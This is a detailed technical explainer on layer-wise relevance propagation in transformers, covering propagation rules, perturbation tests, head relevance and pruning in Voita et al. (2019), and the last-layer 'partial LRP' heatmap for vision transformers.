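# Partial layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining transformer models

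## Relevance propagation and the parts of a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from the score the network gives to one answer, such as the class "cat" for a photograph, and passes that score backward through the layers, dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it. The share assigned to a neuron, word or pixel is its relevance, and relevances drawn over an image make a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers without attention layers. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image classifiers, contain operations that the 2015 rules do not fit, so researchers have often run LRP through only part of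 the network. The benefits and drawbacks of doing so depend on which part they leave out.

### Inside a transformer block

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built for machine translation and used vectors of 512 numbers. It has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. Each is a stack of six layers, also known as blocks. An encoder block consists of attention and a small feed-forward network.

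Attention moves information between tokens. The block multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how strongly the first token draws on the second. The block divides these scores by the square root of the key length $d_k$, because long vectors tend to give large dot products, and large scores push the next step into a range where gradients nearly vanish. That next step is the softmax, which raises $e$ to each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new vector is then the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation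 is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The softmax outputs the attention map, a square matrix in which row $i$ contains token $i$'s attention weights over all tokens. The formula has a value path, which carries token content to the output through $V$, weighted by attention, and a query–key path, which computes the weights from $Q$ and $K$ using the softmax. Much of the later disagreement over LRP in transformers is about whether relevance should follow the query–key path at all.

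Each block runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per block, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The block joins the eight outputs into 512 numbers and multiplies them by another learned matrix. The encoder has six blocks, and so 48 heads. The decoder has two kinds of heads. In the first, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second combines queries from the decoder with keys and values from the encoder.

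The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (ReLU), and maps the result back to 512. A residual connection around both the attention and the feed-forward network adds each part's input to its output. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) then subtracts the mean of the token's vector, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. So each part computes $\text{LayerNorm}(x+\text{Sublayer}(x))$. The residual connection lets a token's content move up the network without passing through attention, so any explanation of a score has to divide credit between the residual connection and the part it bypasses.

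The only change a transformer needs for images is to take patches as tokens instead of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a plain transformer to sequences of image patches and found that it classified images very well after pre-training on large amounts of data. In this vision transformer (ViT), each token is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, flattened and mapped to a vector. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patch tokens. The model adds an extra token, [CLS], which doesn't correspond to any patch, and the classifier at the top uses only the final [CLS] vector. BERT, a widely used text model, classifies text in the same way. The [CLS] row of an attention map therefore holds one weight per patch or word, and the patch weights can be arranged back into an image. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability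 Beyond Attention Visualization*, say that people commonly use such weights as explanations. They call this practice myopic because it ignores the values and every layer outside attention.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

In a linear model, the score for class $c$ is $f_c(x)=\sum_i w_{ic}x_i+b_c$, so input $i$ contributes exactly $w_{ic}x_i$, and these contributions explain the score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as an extension of this decomposition to networks with many nonlinear layers. The contributions depend on both the weight and the input, which distinguishes LRP from sensitivity analysis, an older method that measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. For a linear model, sensitivity analysis returns $w_p^2$ or $|w_p|$, whatever the pixel's value. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise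 Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out that one would intuitively call a feature relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is also present in the image.

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a constraint rather than by one formula. The total relevance has to stay the same from layer to layer:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_{j}R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_{i}R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_{p}R_p^{(1)}.$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and $p$ runs over the input pixels. This property is called conservation. The score $f(x)$ is normally the class score before any final softmax turns it into a probability. One can start from any class, including one the network did not predict, and negative relevance marks evidence against that class.

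The basic rule that Bach and colleagues proposed gives each input the same share of a neuron's relevance as it had of the neuron's sum. Write $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ for what neuron $i$ sends to neuron $j$ in the forward pass, and $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$ for the total, including the bias $b_j$. Then

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

In a small example, a layer has three inputs, $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=1$, and two neurons, A and B, without biases. The weights into A are 1, 2 and −1, so the inputs contribute 2, 2 and −1, and A equals 3. The weights into B are 1, 1 and −1, so the inputs contribute 2, 1 and −1, and B equals 2. Both values are positive, so a ReLU doesn't change them. The class score is twice A plus B, which is 8. Propagating this score back gives A a relevance of 6 and B a relevance of 2. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions.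 A's relevance splits into 4, 4 and −2, and B's into 2, 1 and −1. The inputs therefore have total relevances of 6, 5 and −3, which sum to the class score of 8.

| Input | Sent to A | Sent to B | Basic rule | Positive contributions only | Split by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=2$ | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4.33 | 3.4 |
| $x_2=1$ | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 | 2.9 |
| $x_3=1$ | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 1.7 |
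| Total | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Many ways of dividing a score satisfy conservation, and some of them plainly misrepresent what each input contributed. The last column gives an example in which relevance is split by the absolute size of each contribution, as in a counterexample that Bach and colleagues gave for a one-layer model. The total is still 8, but the third input receives positive relevance even though it lowered the score.

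Conservation is also only approximate in practice. If A had a bias of 1, its total would be 4, and a quarter of its relevance would be lost to the bias. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ become enormous. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues added a small constant $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as $z_j$, to the denominator. The constant also absorbs some relevance, and a very large one absorbs nearly all of it.

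Another remedy for small denominators is to handle positive and negative contributions separately. Bach and colleagues weighted the two groups by factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to one. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ the rule keeps positive contributions only:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j ,\qquad z^{+}=\max(0,z).$$

In the example, A now divides its 6 equally between the first two inputs, and B divides its 2 in the ratio 2 : 1. The relevance values cannot explode, because every share lies between zero and one. However, the evidence against the class is lost, as the third row of the table shows. Chefer and colleagues adjust this variant for transformers. After a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, so keeping only the positive weights is enough. Many transformers instead use GELU, which also outputs negative values, so Chefer and colleagues keep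 every pair whose product $x_iw_{ij}$ is not negative, including a negative input times a negative weight.

### What the original rules did not cover

Bach and colleagues stated that their rules directly fit only layers in which the activation of neuron $j$ has the form $x_j=g_j\left(\sum_i h_{ij}(x_i)\right)$, where a function $g_j$ is applied to a sum with one term per input. The rules ignore $g_j$ when dividing relevance among the inputs, so relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. For layers further from this form, such as the local renormalization in some image networks of the time, they suggested a first-order Taylor approximation. Several operations in a transformer block either break the form or fit it badly.

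The most important difficulty is the product of two activations. A linear layer multiplies each input by a weight fixed in training, so all the relevance of each term goes to the input. Attention multiplies attention weights by values, both of which change with the sentence or image. Suppose an attention weight of 0.67 multiplies a value of 3, adding about 2 to the output. The basic rule determines how much relevance this contribution gets, but not how to divide it between the weight and the value. Crediting both in full counts the relevance twice and violates conservation. The product of queries and keys, computed one step earlier, raises the same difficulty.

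The softmax has no separate term for each input, because every weight in a row depends on every score in that row through the shared denominator. A higher score for one token therefore lowers the weights of all the others. Similarly, LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation that depends on the entire vector. In both cases, a poorly chosen propagation rule can lose relevance.

Residual sums have the right form for the basic rule because they are plain additions, but their two branches can have opposite signs. If one branch contributes 10 and the other −9, the rule assigns them 10 and −9 times the relevance of the sum. These shares add up to the correct total, but each is far too large in magnitude.

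### Restricting by depth, by path or by selection

Researchers can either write new propagation rules for the operations that cause these problems or avoid sending relevance through them in one of several ways.

Restriction by depth means stopping the propagation before it reaches the input. This is reasonable because relevance is conserved. *What is relevant in a text document?* notes that relevances sum to the class score at every intermediate layer, so stopping at any layer still gives a complete division of the score, among neurons or heads instead of pixels. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, describe LRP as a way to compute how much neurons at one point in a network contribute to neurons at another. They used it to measure how much each encoder head of a translation model contributed to the model's top-scoring output token, rather than to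 assign relevance to the source words.

Chefer and colleagues criticized this application as limited because it did not propagate relevance back to the input. They then included a heatmap version of it among their baselines under the name "partial LRP". The name is still used in work on vision transformers, where it usually means a heatmap made from the LRP relevance of the last attention map. The most common sense of "partial" is therefore one form of restriction by depth. Such a heatmap ignores what the earlier blocks did. By the last block, the vector at a given position already contains content from other patches, so relevance at that position may not belong to the patch that started there.

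Restricting propagation by path lets relevance reach the input, but only through some of the operations. The usual choice is to keep the value path and close the query–key path. The attention weights are then treated as constants, like the learned weights of a linear layer, so there is no ambiguity about how to divide relevance between the factors of a product, and the softmax needs no rule. The 2022 method later known as CP-LRP works this way, while AttnLRP, from 2024, also propagates relevance through the query–key path, using its own rules. Value-only propagation misses any influence that a token has on the attention weights. For example, a token whose key matches every query strongly but whose value is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the weighted sum, yet it reduces the weight on all the other tokens and so changes the output. Value-only propagation assigns this token almost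 no relevance in that attention layer.

Restriction by selection limits which components may carry relevance. The method propagates relevance back to a layer of heads, keeps the selected heads' relevance, sets the rest to zero, and continues toward the input. If the propagation rules below that layer conserve relevance, the result adds up to the selected heads' relevance rather than the whole score. It therefore shows which inputs mattered through these heads and does not explain the full prediction. A method can also combine restrictions, for instance by following selected heads along the value path only, so the term "partial" is uninformative unless the reader knows what the method left out.

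### Testing a heatmap by removing inputs

Different restrictions give different heatmaps for the same prediction, and inspection by eye does not tell which is right. Disagreement of this kind is normal in the field. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the conservation rule as one of five mathematical choices that determine what an explanation method returns. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

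The usual check is a perturbation test, which removes inputs in order of relevance and measures how the model's output changes. Bach and colleagues ran an early version on handwritten digits, flipping pixels between black and white. The score of the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, but very slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero.

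Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They ranked regions of 9 by 9 pixels by relevance and replaced them one after another with random values, most relevant first. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the number of replacements, their measure for one image is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right),$$

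which they averaged over all images and called the area over the perturbation curve. Say a score of 8 falls to 4, then 2, then 1. The measure is (0+4+6+7)/4, or 4.25. An ordering that takes the score through 7 and 5 before it reaches 1 gets 2.75, although both orderings removed the same three regions. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, with 100 replaced regions per image, LRP had a larger area than sensitivity analysis and than deconvolution, another backward-pass method. On one collection sensitivity analysis did worse than a random ordering.

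The test can also remove the least relevant regions first. If the heatmap is good, the prediction should then stay intact for as long as possible, because the model supposedly did not need those regions. Chefer and colleagues apply both versions to ViT, masking pixels from most to least relevant in the positive perturbation test and in the reverse order in the negative test. In both, they record the model's accuracy and take the area under the curve between 10% and 90% of pixels removed. A good heatmap gives a low area in the positive test and a high area in the negative test. This is easy to confuse when comparing papers, because Samek and colleagues measured the area over the curve, so a high number is good when the most relevant regions are removed first.

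Neither direction requires anyone to say what the model should have used. The heatmap sets the order and the score is computed from the model's own output, so it measures faithfulness to the model. A faithful heatmap can still differ from what people would mark as important, as the digits show. For a classifier that has to tell a 3 from an 8, the blank area on the left of the 3 is strong evidence. Bach and colleagues found high relevance on such empty pixels, and inverting them turned threes into eights. A person asked to outline the digit would have left those pixels out, so a test against that outline would have given the heatmap a lower score even though it was correct about the classifier. Similarly, a classifier may rely on blue sky to recognize an airplane in a photograph.

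Perturbation scores can be misleading because an image full of random or masked squares is unlike anything in the training data. Part of the drop in the model's score may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the loss of evidence. Sarpong and Commey list such unnatural inputs among the known failure modes of explanation methods. Samek and colleagues chose random replacement on purpose because they consider a region relevant if destroying its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. This definition is defensible, but it makes every result depend on how the content is removed, so two heatmaps can be compared fairly only if both are tested with the same removal method.

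## Head relevance in machine translation: Voita et al., 2019

Voita and colleagues used LRP to score how much each encoder head of a transformer contributes to its translation, which attention maps don't show. Earlier analyses averaged the attention weights over all heads or looked only at the largest weights. Both approaches treat a head that hardly affects the output like one that determines it.

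### From an output score to head relevance

The propagation rules came from Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017). *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* adapted LRP to a Chinese–English model built from recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. They carried relevance all the way to the word vectors and used it to study individual mistakes. In one example, the model left out the Chinese word for a house of parliament and ended the translation too early. The attention weights pointed to the missing word, but the end-of-sentence marker had more relevance.

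Voita and colleagues applied the same rules to the transformer. At each step of a translation, the decoder computes a score for every token in a vocabulary of about 32,000. Propagation starts from the highest of these scores, the top-1 logit, so it explains the model's own choice and not the reference translation. Wherever a neuron is a weighted sum, relevance moves down by the basic rule from Bach and colleagues, without the stabilizing constant, and activation functions again leave it unchanged. For a neuron $v$ that is a product, Ding and colleagues had added a rule that gives each factor $u$ the fraction

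$$w_{u\to v}=\frac{u}{\sum_{u'}u'},$$

where $u'$ runs over all the factors of the product.

The product rule is one way to divide relevance between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. If the weight is 0.67 and the value is 3, the weight gets 0.67/3.67 of the relevance, or 18%, and the value gets 82%. The rule conserves relevance because the shares add up to one, but the split is hard to justify. Multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing the next matrix by 10 leaves every output unchanged, yet the weight's share falls to about 2%. The rule is also unstable when the factors have opposite signs. If the value is −0.6, the weight gets about 9.6 times the available relevance and the value gets about −8.6 times.

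The appendix that sets out these rules has none specifically for the softmax or LayerNorm. Voita, Sennrich and Titov acknowledge in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) that neither the 2017 nor the 2019 paper describes any extension beyond the original LRP rules. This gap matters most for the lowest encoder layer, because relevance must pass through the decoder and five other encoder layers to reach it.

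Propagation stops at the outputs of the heads in the encoder layer of interest. Three further steps turn the relevance of those neurons into a score for each head:

1. Add up the relevance of all the neurons in the head.
2. Divide by the total for all heads in the layer, so that the shares sum to one.
3. Average the shares over all generation steps in a development set, a collection of sentences held out from training.

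For example, suppose a layer has two heads, A and B, of two neurons each. At the first generation step, a relevance of 8 reaches one neuron of the attention output. Head A contributed 3 and 1 to that neuron, and head B contributed 2 and −1, for a sum of 5. The four neurons therefore receive 4.8, 1.6, 3.2 and −1.6, which gives head A 6.4 and head B 1.6. At the second step, a relevance of 20 arrives, and the contributions are 0.5 and 0.5 from A and 2 and 1 from B, so head A gets 5 and head B gets 15.

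| Head | Step 1 (share) | Step 2 (share) | Sum of relevance | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 (0.80) | 5 (0.25) | 11.4 | 0.525 |
| B | 1.6 (0.20) | 15 (0.75) | 16.6 | 0.475 |

Head B has more relevance in total, but head A has the higher score because normalization gives every generation step the same weight. Voita, Sennrich and Titov later found that the source sentence's share of the relevance falls as a translation gets longer, so without normalization the first few words would tend to count for more than the rest. But normalization also means that scores from different layers are not comparable. A share of 0.5 in a layer that received little relevance may amount to less than a share of 0.1 in a layer that received a lot.

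In a blog post about the paper, Voita says the method differs from the usual attribution methods in computer vision because it measures the importance of a part of the network instead of an input element, and does so on average rather than for a single prediction. Averaging also means that a head that is crucial for a rare construction but contributes little otherwise will get a low score. This is a realistic concern, since *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites newer work with learned gates in which a head's effect can depend on context.

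### Roles of the top-ranked heads

Voita and colleagues trained models with six encoder layers of eight heads to translate English into Russian, German and French. For each language they used 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. They trained another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of subtitles from OpenSubtitles. In each layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the others. If all eight heads in a layer mattered equally, each would have a relevance of 0.125.

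Voita et al. compared this relevance ranking with a simpler measure called confidence, which is a head's largest attention weight, averaged over tokens and ignoring the end-of-sentence symbol. A confident head usually puts most of its attention on a single token. Confidence and relevance agreed reasonably well, with one clear exception in the first layer.

Voita et al. examined attention maps, especially those of heads with high relevance, to find out what the important heads do. They identified three roles and then defined a test for each.

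A head is positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, which in practice was the token just before or just after. Positional heads were largely the same heads that had the highest confidence and relevance. Their average largest weight was above 0.8 in every language pair.

Syntactic heads connect words that stand in a particular grammatical relation. Voita and colleagues ran a parser over held-out sentences and counted how often a head's largest weight linked, for example, a verb to its object. Many related words stand at a typical distance from each other, so a head that always attends two words ahead could score well without tracking grammar. They therefore required a head to score at least 10% above a baseline that always predicts the most common distance. In the English–Russian WMT model, the best head linked verbs to their direct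 objects 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. For verbs and their subjects, the figures were 45% and 35% in the WMT model and 77% and 45% in the subtitle model. The evidence is weaker for adjectives, since the best head linked nouns to their adjectives 74% of the time on WMT, against 72% for the baseline.

The third role, attending to rare words, belongs to the first-layer exception. In all four models, one head in the first layer had much higher relevance than any other head in that layer, although its largest attention weight was low on average. This head points to the rarest words in the sentence. Among sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent, the subtitle model's head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, the largest weight went to one of the two rarest tokens in more than half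 of such sentences. Ranking by confidence alone would have placed this head low, so it is the paper's best example of LRP revealing something that attention weights would not. However, relevance scores depend most on the propagation rules in the first layer, where this head is located.

### Pruning with learned gates

Voita and colleagues tested whether the model can do without the low-ranked heads, which a relevance ranking does not show. They pruned (removed) heads without using LRP. They multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and trained the model to close as many gates as possible. The gates do not depend on the sentence, so a closed gate removes the head permanently.

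The natural penalty is the number of open gates, known as the $L_0$ norm. However, this number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The researchers replaced each gate during training with a random variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between, and penalized the probability that it is not 0:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\bigl(1-P(g_i=0)\bigr).$$

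If three gates have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being open, the expected number of open gates is the sum, 1.5. A larger $\lambda$ removes more heads. In practice nearly all gates ended up either almost fully closed or fully open, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. Training started from the finished translation model. When pruning the encoder, the researchers kept the decoder's parameters fixed so that the decoder could not take over the functions of the removed encoder heads.

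Voita et al. measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. On English–Russian WMT data, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the original with only 10 of its 48 encoder heads. On subtitles, it lost 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads left. With 4 heads across six layers, at least two layers had none, so tokens exchanged no information in those layers and the residual connection was the only link to the layer below.

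In a second experiment, Voita et al. put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder. During training, encoder heads closed first, and the heads through which the decoder attends to the encoder's output stayed open longest. This is unsurprising because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence.

Chefer and colleagues later wrote that the relevance scores had not been directly evaluated but had been used "for pruning less relevant attention heads". The second claim is mistaken, because the translation loss and the penalty, not the relevance scores, determined which heads were removed. The BLEU results are therefore not a direct test of the LRP ranking, and the comparison between relevance and pruning is indirect.

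### How far pruning confirms the ranking

Voita and colleagues present the pruning results as support for the LRP analysis. The two methods draw on different information, since LRP uses the activations of a fixed model, while the gates respond to translation quality as the model adapts to losing heads. Both indicate that most of the encoder's useful attention comes from a small share of its heads. When pruning removed about two thirds of the subtitle model's encoder heads, the remaining 17 still covered every role the researchers had identified. The apparent importance of these roles is therefore unlikely to be just an artifact of the propagation rules.

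But the paper shows this agreement only for roles, not for individual heads. It doesn't report how many of the top-ranked heads survived pruning or how closely relevance predicted survival. The researchers identified the roles by looking mainly at heads with high relevance, so they were less likely to notice a role whose heads LRP had scored too low. Also, as pruning left fewer heads, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well, so a surviving head was not necessarily important for the same reason as before.

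*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes this problem in general terms. A head's importance can mean the damage from removing it while the other heads stay fixed, or the damage after they have adapted. The paper considers the second meaning more practical, because nobody trains a transformer to work with one head suddenly missing. But if the other heads change too much, they no longer correspond one-to-one to the original heads, and findings about them may not apply to the original model. LRP scores describe the original, unadapted model, so removal without retraining is the closer comparison.

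Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads in this way from a larger English–French model with 96 encoder heads. Removing a single encoder head changed BLEU significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those BLEU rose, which is consistent with only a few heads being important. However, when they removed heads cumulatively from the entire model, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive, they could remove only about 20% before quality dropped noticeably. The much higher figure of 38 out of 48 encoder heads is therefore probably due in large part to retraining, although the two experiments also differ in the model and in which heads they removed.

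After retraining, it may matter little which heads were removed. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) used a model of the same size as Voita's, also trained on 2.5 million English–Russian pairs. They removed heads at random and then fine-tuned the model. Removing 60% of the 144 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. They also compared keeping most heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found important with removing most heads from those layers, and the results were very similar. With 40% of heads removed, the model that lost most heads from those layers scored higher, 29.57 against 29.17.

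Budhraja and colleagues also used the head counts from Voita and colleagues' second experiment, so learned and random choices of heads can be roughly compared. The table shows the change in BLEU from each study's full model. The full model scored 29.6 in Voita and colleagues' study and 29.09 in Budhraja and colleagues' study. The third column shows results for models that Voita and colleagues trained from scratch with the same heads missing.

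| Heads left of 144 | Learned gates | Trained from scratch | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.85 |

With about half the heads left, a random choice is almost as good as a learned one, so successful pruning at that level is poor evidence that the surviving heads were special. With 26 heads left, the learned gates beat random choice by more than one BLEU point. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter under heavy pruning, which is also where Voita and colleagues observed specialized heads surviving. The comparison is imperfect because the studies differ in training and Budhraja and colleagues swapped the numbers for the two kinds of decoder heads. Budhraja and colleagues also did not prune the encoder alone, so the result with 10 encoder heads has no random control.

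*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible theoretical explanation for why so many heads are dispensable. In its simplified mathematical model of attention, roughly one head per hidden feature of the data is enough, and the surplus heads can be removed with little loss. A trained network can therefore contain both specialized heads and many removable ones, but this doesn't establish that LRP can tell them apart.

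The perturbation test from the previous section, applied to heads instead of pixels, would test the relevance scores directly. It would remove heads from least to most relevant, without retraining, and compare the loss in BLEU with that of a random order and of the reverse order. Voita and colleagues did not do this. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) pruned BERT's heads in order of an attribution score, but that score came from gradients, not LRP. Such a test also has to account for changes in importance scores as heads are removed, so *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes its scores after each removal. More recent work has tested relevance scores for network components by intervening on those components, but the gates provide only indirect support for the 2019 scores.

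### Stopping at the heads

Chefer and colleagues criticized the method for stopping before the input, but continuing to the source words would not change a head's score, which depends only on the layers above it. Stopping early also avoids further use of the doubtful rules for products and the softmax.

With this restriction, the analysis does not show where a head's relevance comes from. A reader cannot tell from a high score for the rare-word head which words mattered for a given translation. Voita and colleagues show attention maps for this head, but the maps contain raw attention weights rather than relevance. The paper has no heatmap that assigns relevance to source words.

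In their 2020 paper, Voita, Sennrich and Titov had to extend the rules to carry relevance down to every source word and every word already translated. They kept only positive contributions and used a first-order Taylor approximation for the softmax, LayerNorm and residual connections. The heatmap that Chefer and colleagues named partial LRP comes from propagation that stops before the input words, and it has no counterpart in the 2019 paper.

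## The last-layer heatmap called partial LRP

Chefer and colleagues turned head relevance into an image heatmap by propagating it one step further back than Voita and colleagues had. In the last block of a vision transformer, they propagated relevance from each head's output to that head's attention map. Voita's method gives only one score per head, but an attention map has an entry for every pair of tokens, so its relevance can be assigned to individual patches.

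### From a class to a heatmap

The paper defines partial LRP in a single sentence, as the relevance of the last attention map under the usual LRP rules. Combined with the paper's general recipe for turning a matrix over tokens into an image, this gives the following procedure for ViT:

1. Choose a class, and start with a relevance of 1 for that class and 0 for all others.
2. Propagate this relevance through the classifier and the last block's feed-forward network to the outputs of the attention heads.
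3. Pass it on to each head's attention map and stop there.
4. Combine the heads' maps into one.
5. Take the [CLS] row and drop the entry for [CLS] itself.
6. Arrange the remaining 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation.

The chosen class doesn't have to be the one the network predicted. Starting from 1 instead of the class score, as Bach and colleagues did, divides the whole map by that score. This leaves the pattern unchanged, except that a negative score flips the sign of every value in the map.

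Taking only the [CLS] row loses nothing in the last block, because no relevance reaches the other rows. The classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector, and everything above the last attention step processes tokens separately. The interpolation makes the heatmap look more detailed than it is, because it fills 50,176 pixels from 196 numbers. Any gradation within a patch comes from the interpolation rather than the model.

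The definition doesn't specify how to combine the heads, what to do with negative relevance or whether to rescale the result. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, hosts a modified copy of what appears to be the authors' program, with an option for the last layer. The copy's code for the authors' own method closely matches a port in Towhee, a software library that credits their implementation, but the port has no last-layer option. For the last layer, the copy sets negative entries to zero in each head, averages the heads, and then takes the [CLS] row without the [CLS] column. It also halves every entry, which doesn't affect the ranking of patches.

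The order of clipping and averaging can change the map. Suppose one head gives a patch a relevance of 0.2 and another gives it −0.3. Clipping first turns these into 0.2 and 0, so the patch averages 0.1 and appears as evidence for the class. Averaging first gives −0.05, which counts against the class. Clipping first prevents evidence against the class in one head from cancelling evidence for it in another. Someone who implements partial LRP from the paper alone could reasonably choose the other order and get a different heatmap.

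Towhee's drawing code multiplies the heatmap by 255 before coloring it, which only makes sense for values between 0 and 1. If a program rescales each map to that range separately, the colors show which patches matter most within one image but can't be compared between images or classes.

### The relevance of one attention entry

The rule for step 3 comes from the general propagation formula in the paper, which multiplies an input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, and then by the output's relevance divided by the output. Towhee's code computes the simple version of the rule in exactly this form. For attention, write $A[i,j]$ for the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in one head, and $V[j,d]$ for coordinate $d$ of token $j$'s value. The head's output is

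$$O[i,d]=\sum_j A[i,j]\,V[j,d].$$

The derivative of $O[i,d]$ with respect to $A[i,j]$ is $V[j,d]$. If $R_O[i,d]$ is the relevance that has arrived at $O[i,d]$, adding up over the coordinates gives

$$R_A[i,j]=A[i,j]\sum_d V[j,d]\,\frac{R_O[i,d]}{O[i,d]}.$$

This is the matrix-product rule in the appendix by Chefer and colleagues, written for attention. It can be read as raw attention times a correction factor. For each coordinate, the ratio $V[j,d]/O[i,d]$ compares token $j$'s value with the output, the weighted average of all the values. The factor adds up these ratios, each multiplied by the coordinate's relevance. A token therefore gains if its value is large in the coordinates that matter for the class and loses if its value is small there. If all tokens had the same value vector, every ratio would be one and the map would match raw attention up to scale.

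For example, suppose the [CLS] token gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three patches whose values are (1, 3), (4, 1) and (2, 2). To keep the example small, [CLS] gives no weight to itself. The first coordinate of the output is 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.1, and the second is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.2. Now let the chosen class put a relevance of 0.9 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. The first patch gets

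$$0.5\left(1\cdot\frac{0.9}{2.1}+3\cdot\frac{0.1}{2.2}\right)\approx 0.28.$$

The table gives the results for all three patches, and for a second class that puts 0.5 on each coordinate.

| Patch | Attention | Value | Relevance for (0.9, 0.1) | Relevance for (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | (1, 3) | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.30 | (4, 1) | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.20 | (2, 2) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
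| Total | 1.00 | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the first class, patch 2 is the most relevant although patch 1 receives more attention, because patch 2 has a large value in the coordinate that matters. For the second class, patch 1 is the most relevant. Patch 3 hardly changes because its value is close to the average output.

The attention weights, the values and the output are the same for both classes. Only $R_O$, the relevance arriving at the heads, depends on the class, so the map can differ between classes only if $R_O$ does. Raw attention has no such term, so its heatmap is the same for every class.

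Even a large difference in $R_O$ may have little effect if the value vectors are similar. Adding 10 to every value coordinate in the example also raises both output coordinates by 10, which moves all the ratios close to one. With the same output relevances as before, the three patches get 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20 for the first class and 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 for the second. Both maps are now close to the raw attention weights. A large component shared by all the value vectors could therefore make partial LRP nearly class-insensitive, even though its formula depends on the class.

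The formula also determines how much each head contributes to the heatmap. The entries in a head's [CLS] row add up to the relevance of that head's output, the quantity Voita and colleagues summed to get a head's score. Before clipping, a head with a relevance of 0.3 contributes three times as much to the map's total as one with 0.1, whereas a plain average of attention maps gives both the same weight. The heatmap therefore keeps the 2019 idea that heads matter unequally, but applies it to one image instead of averaging over a dataset.

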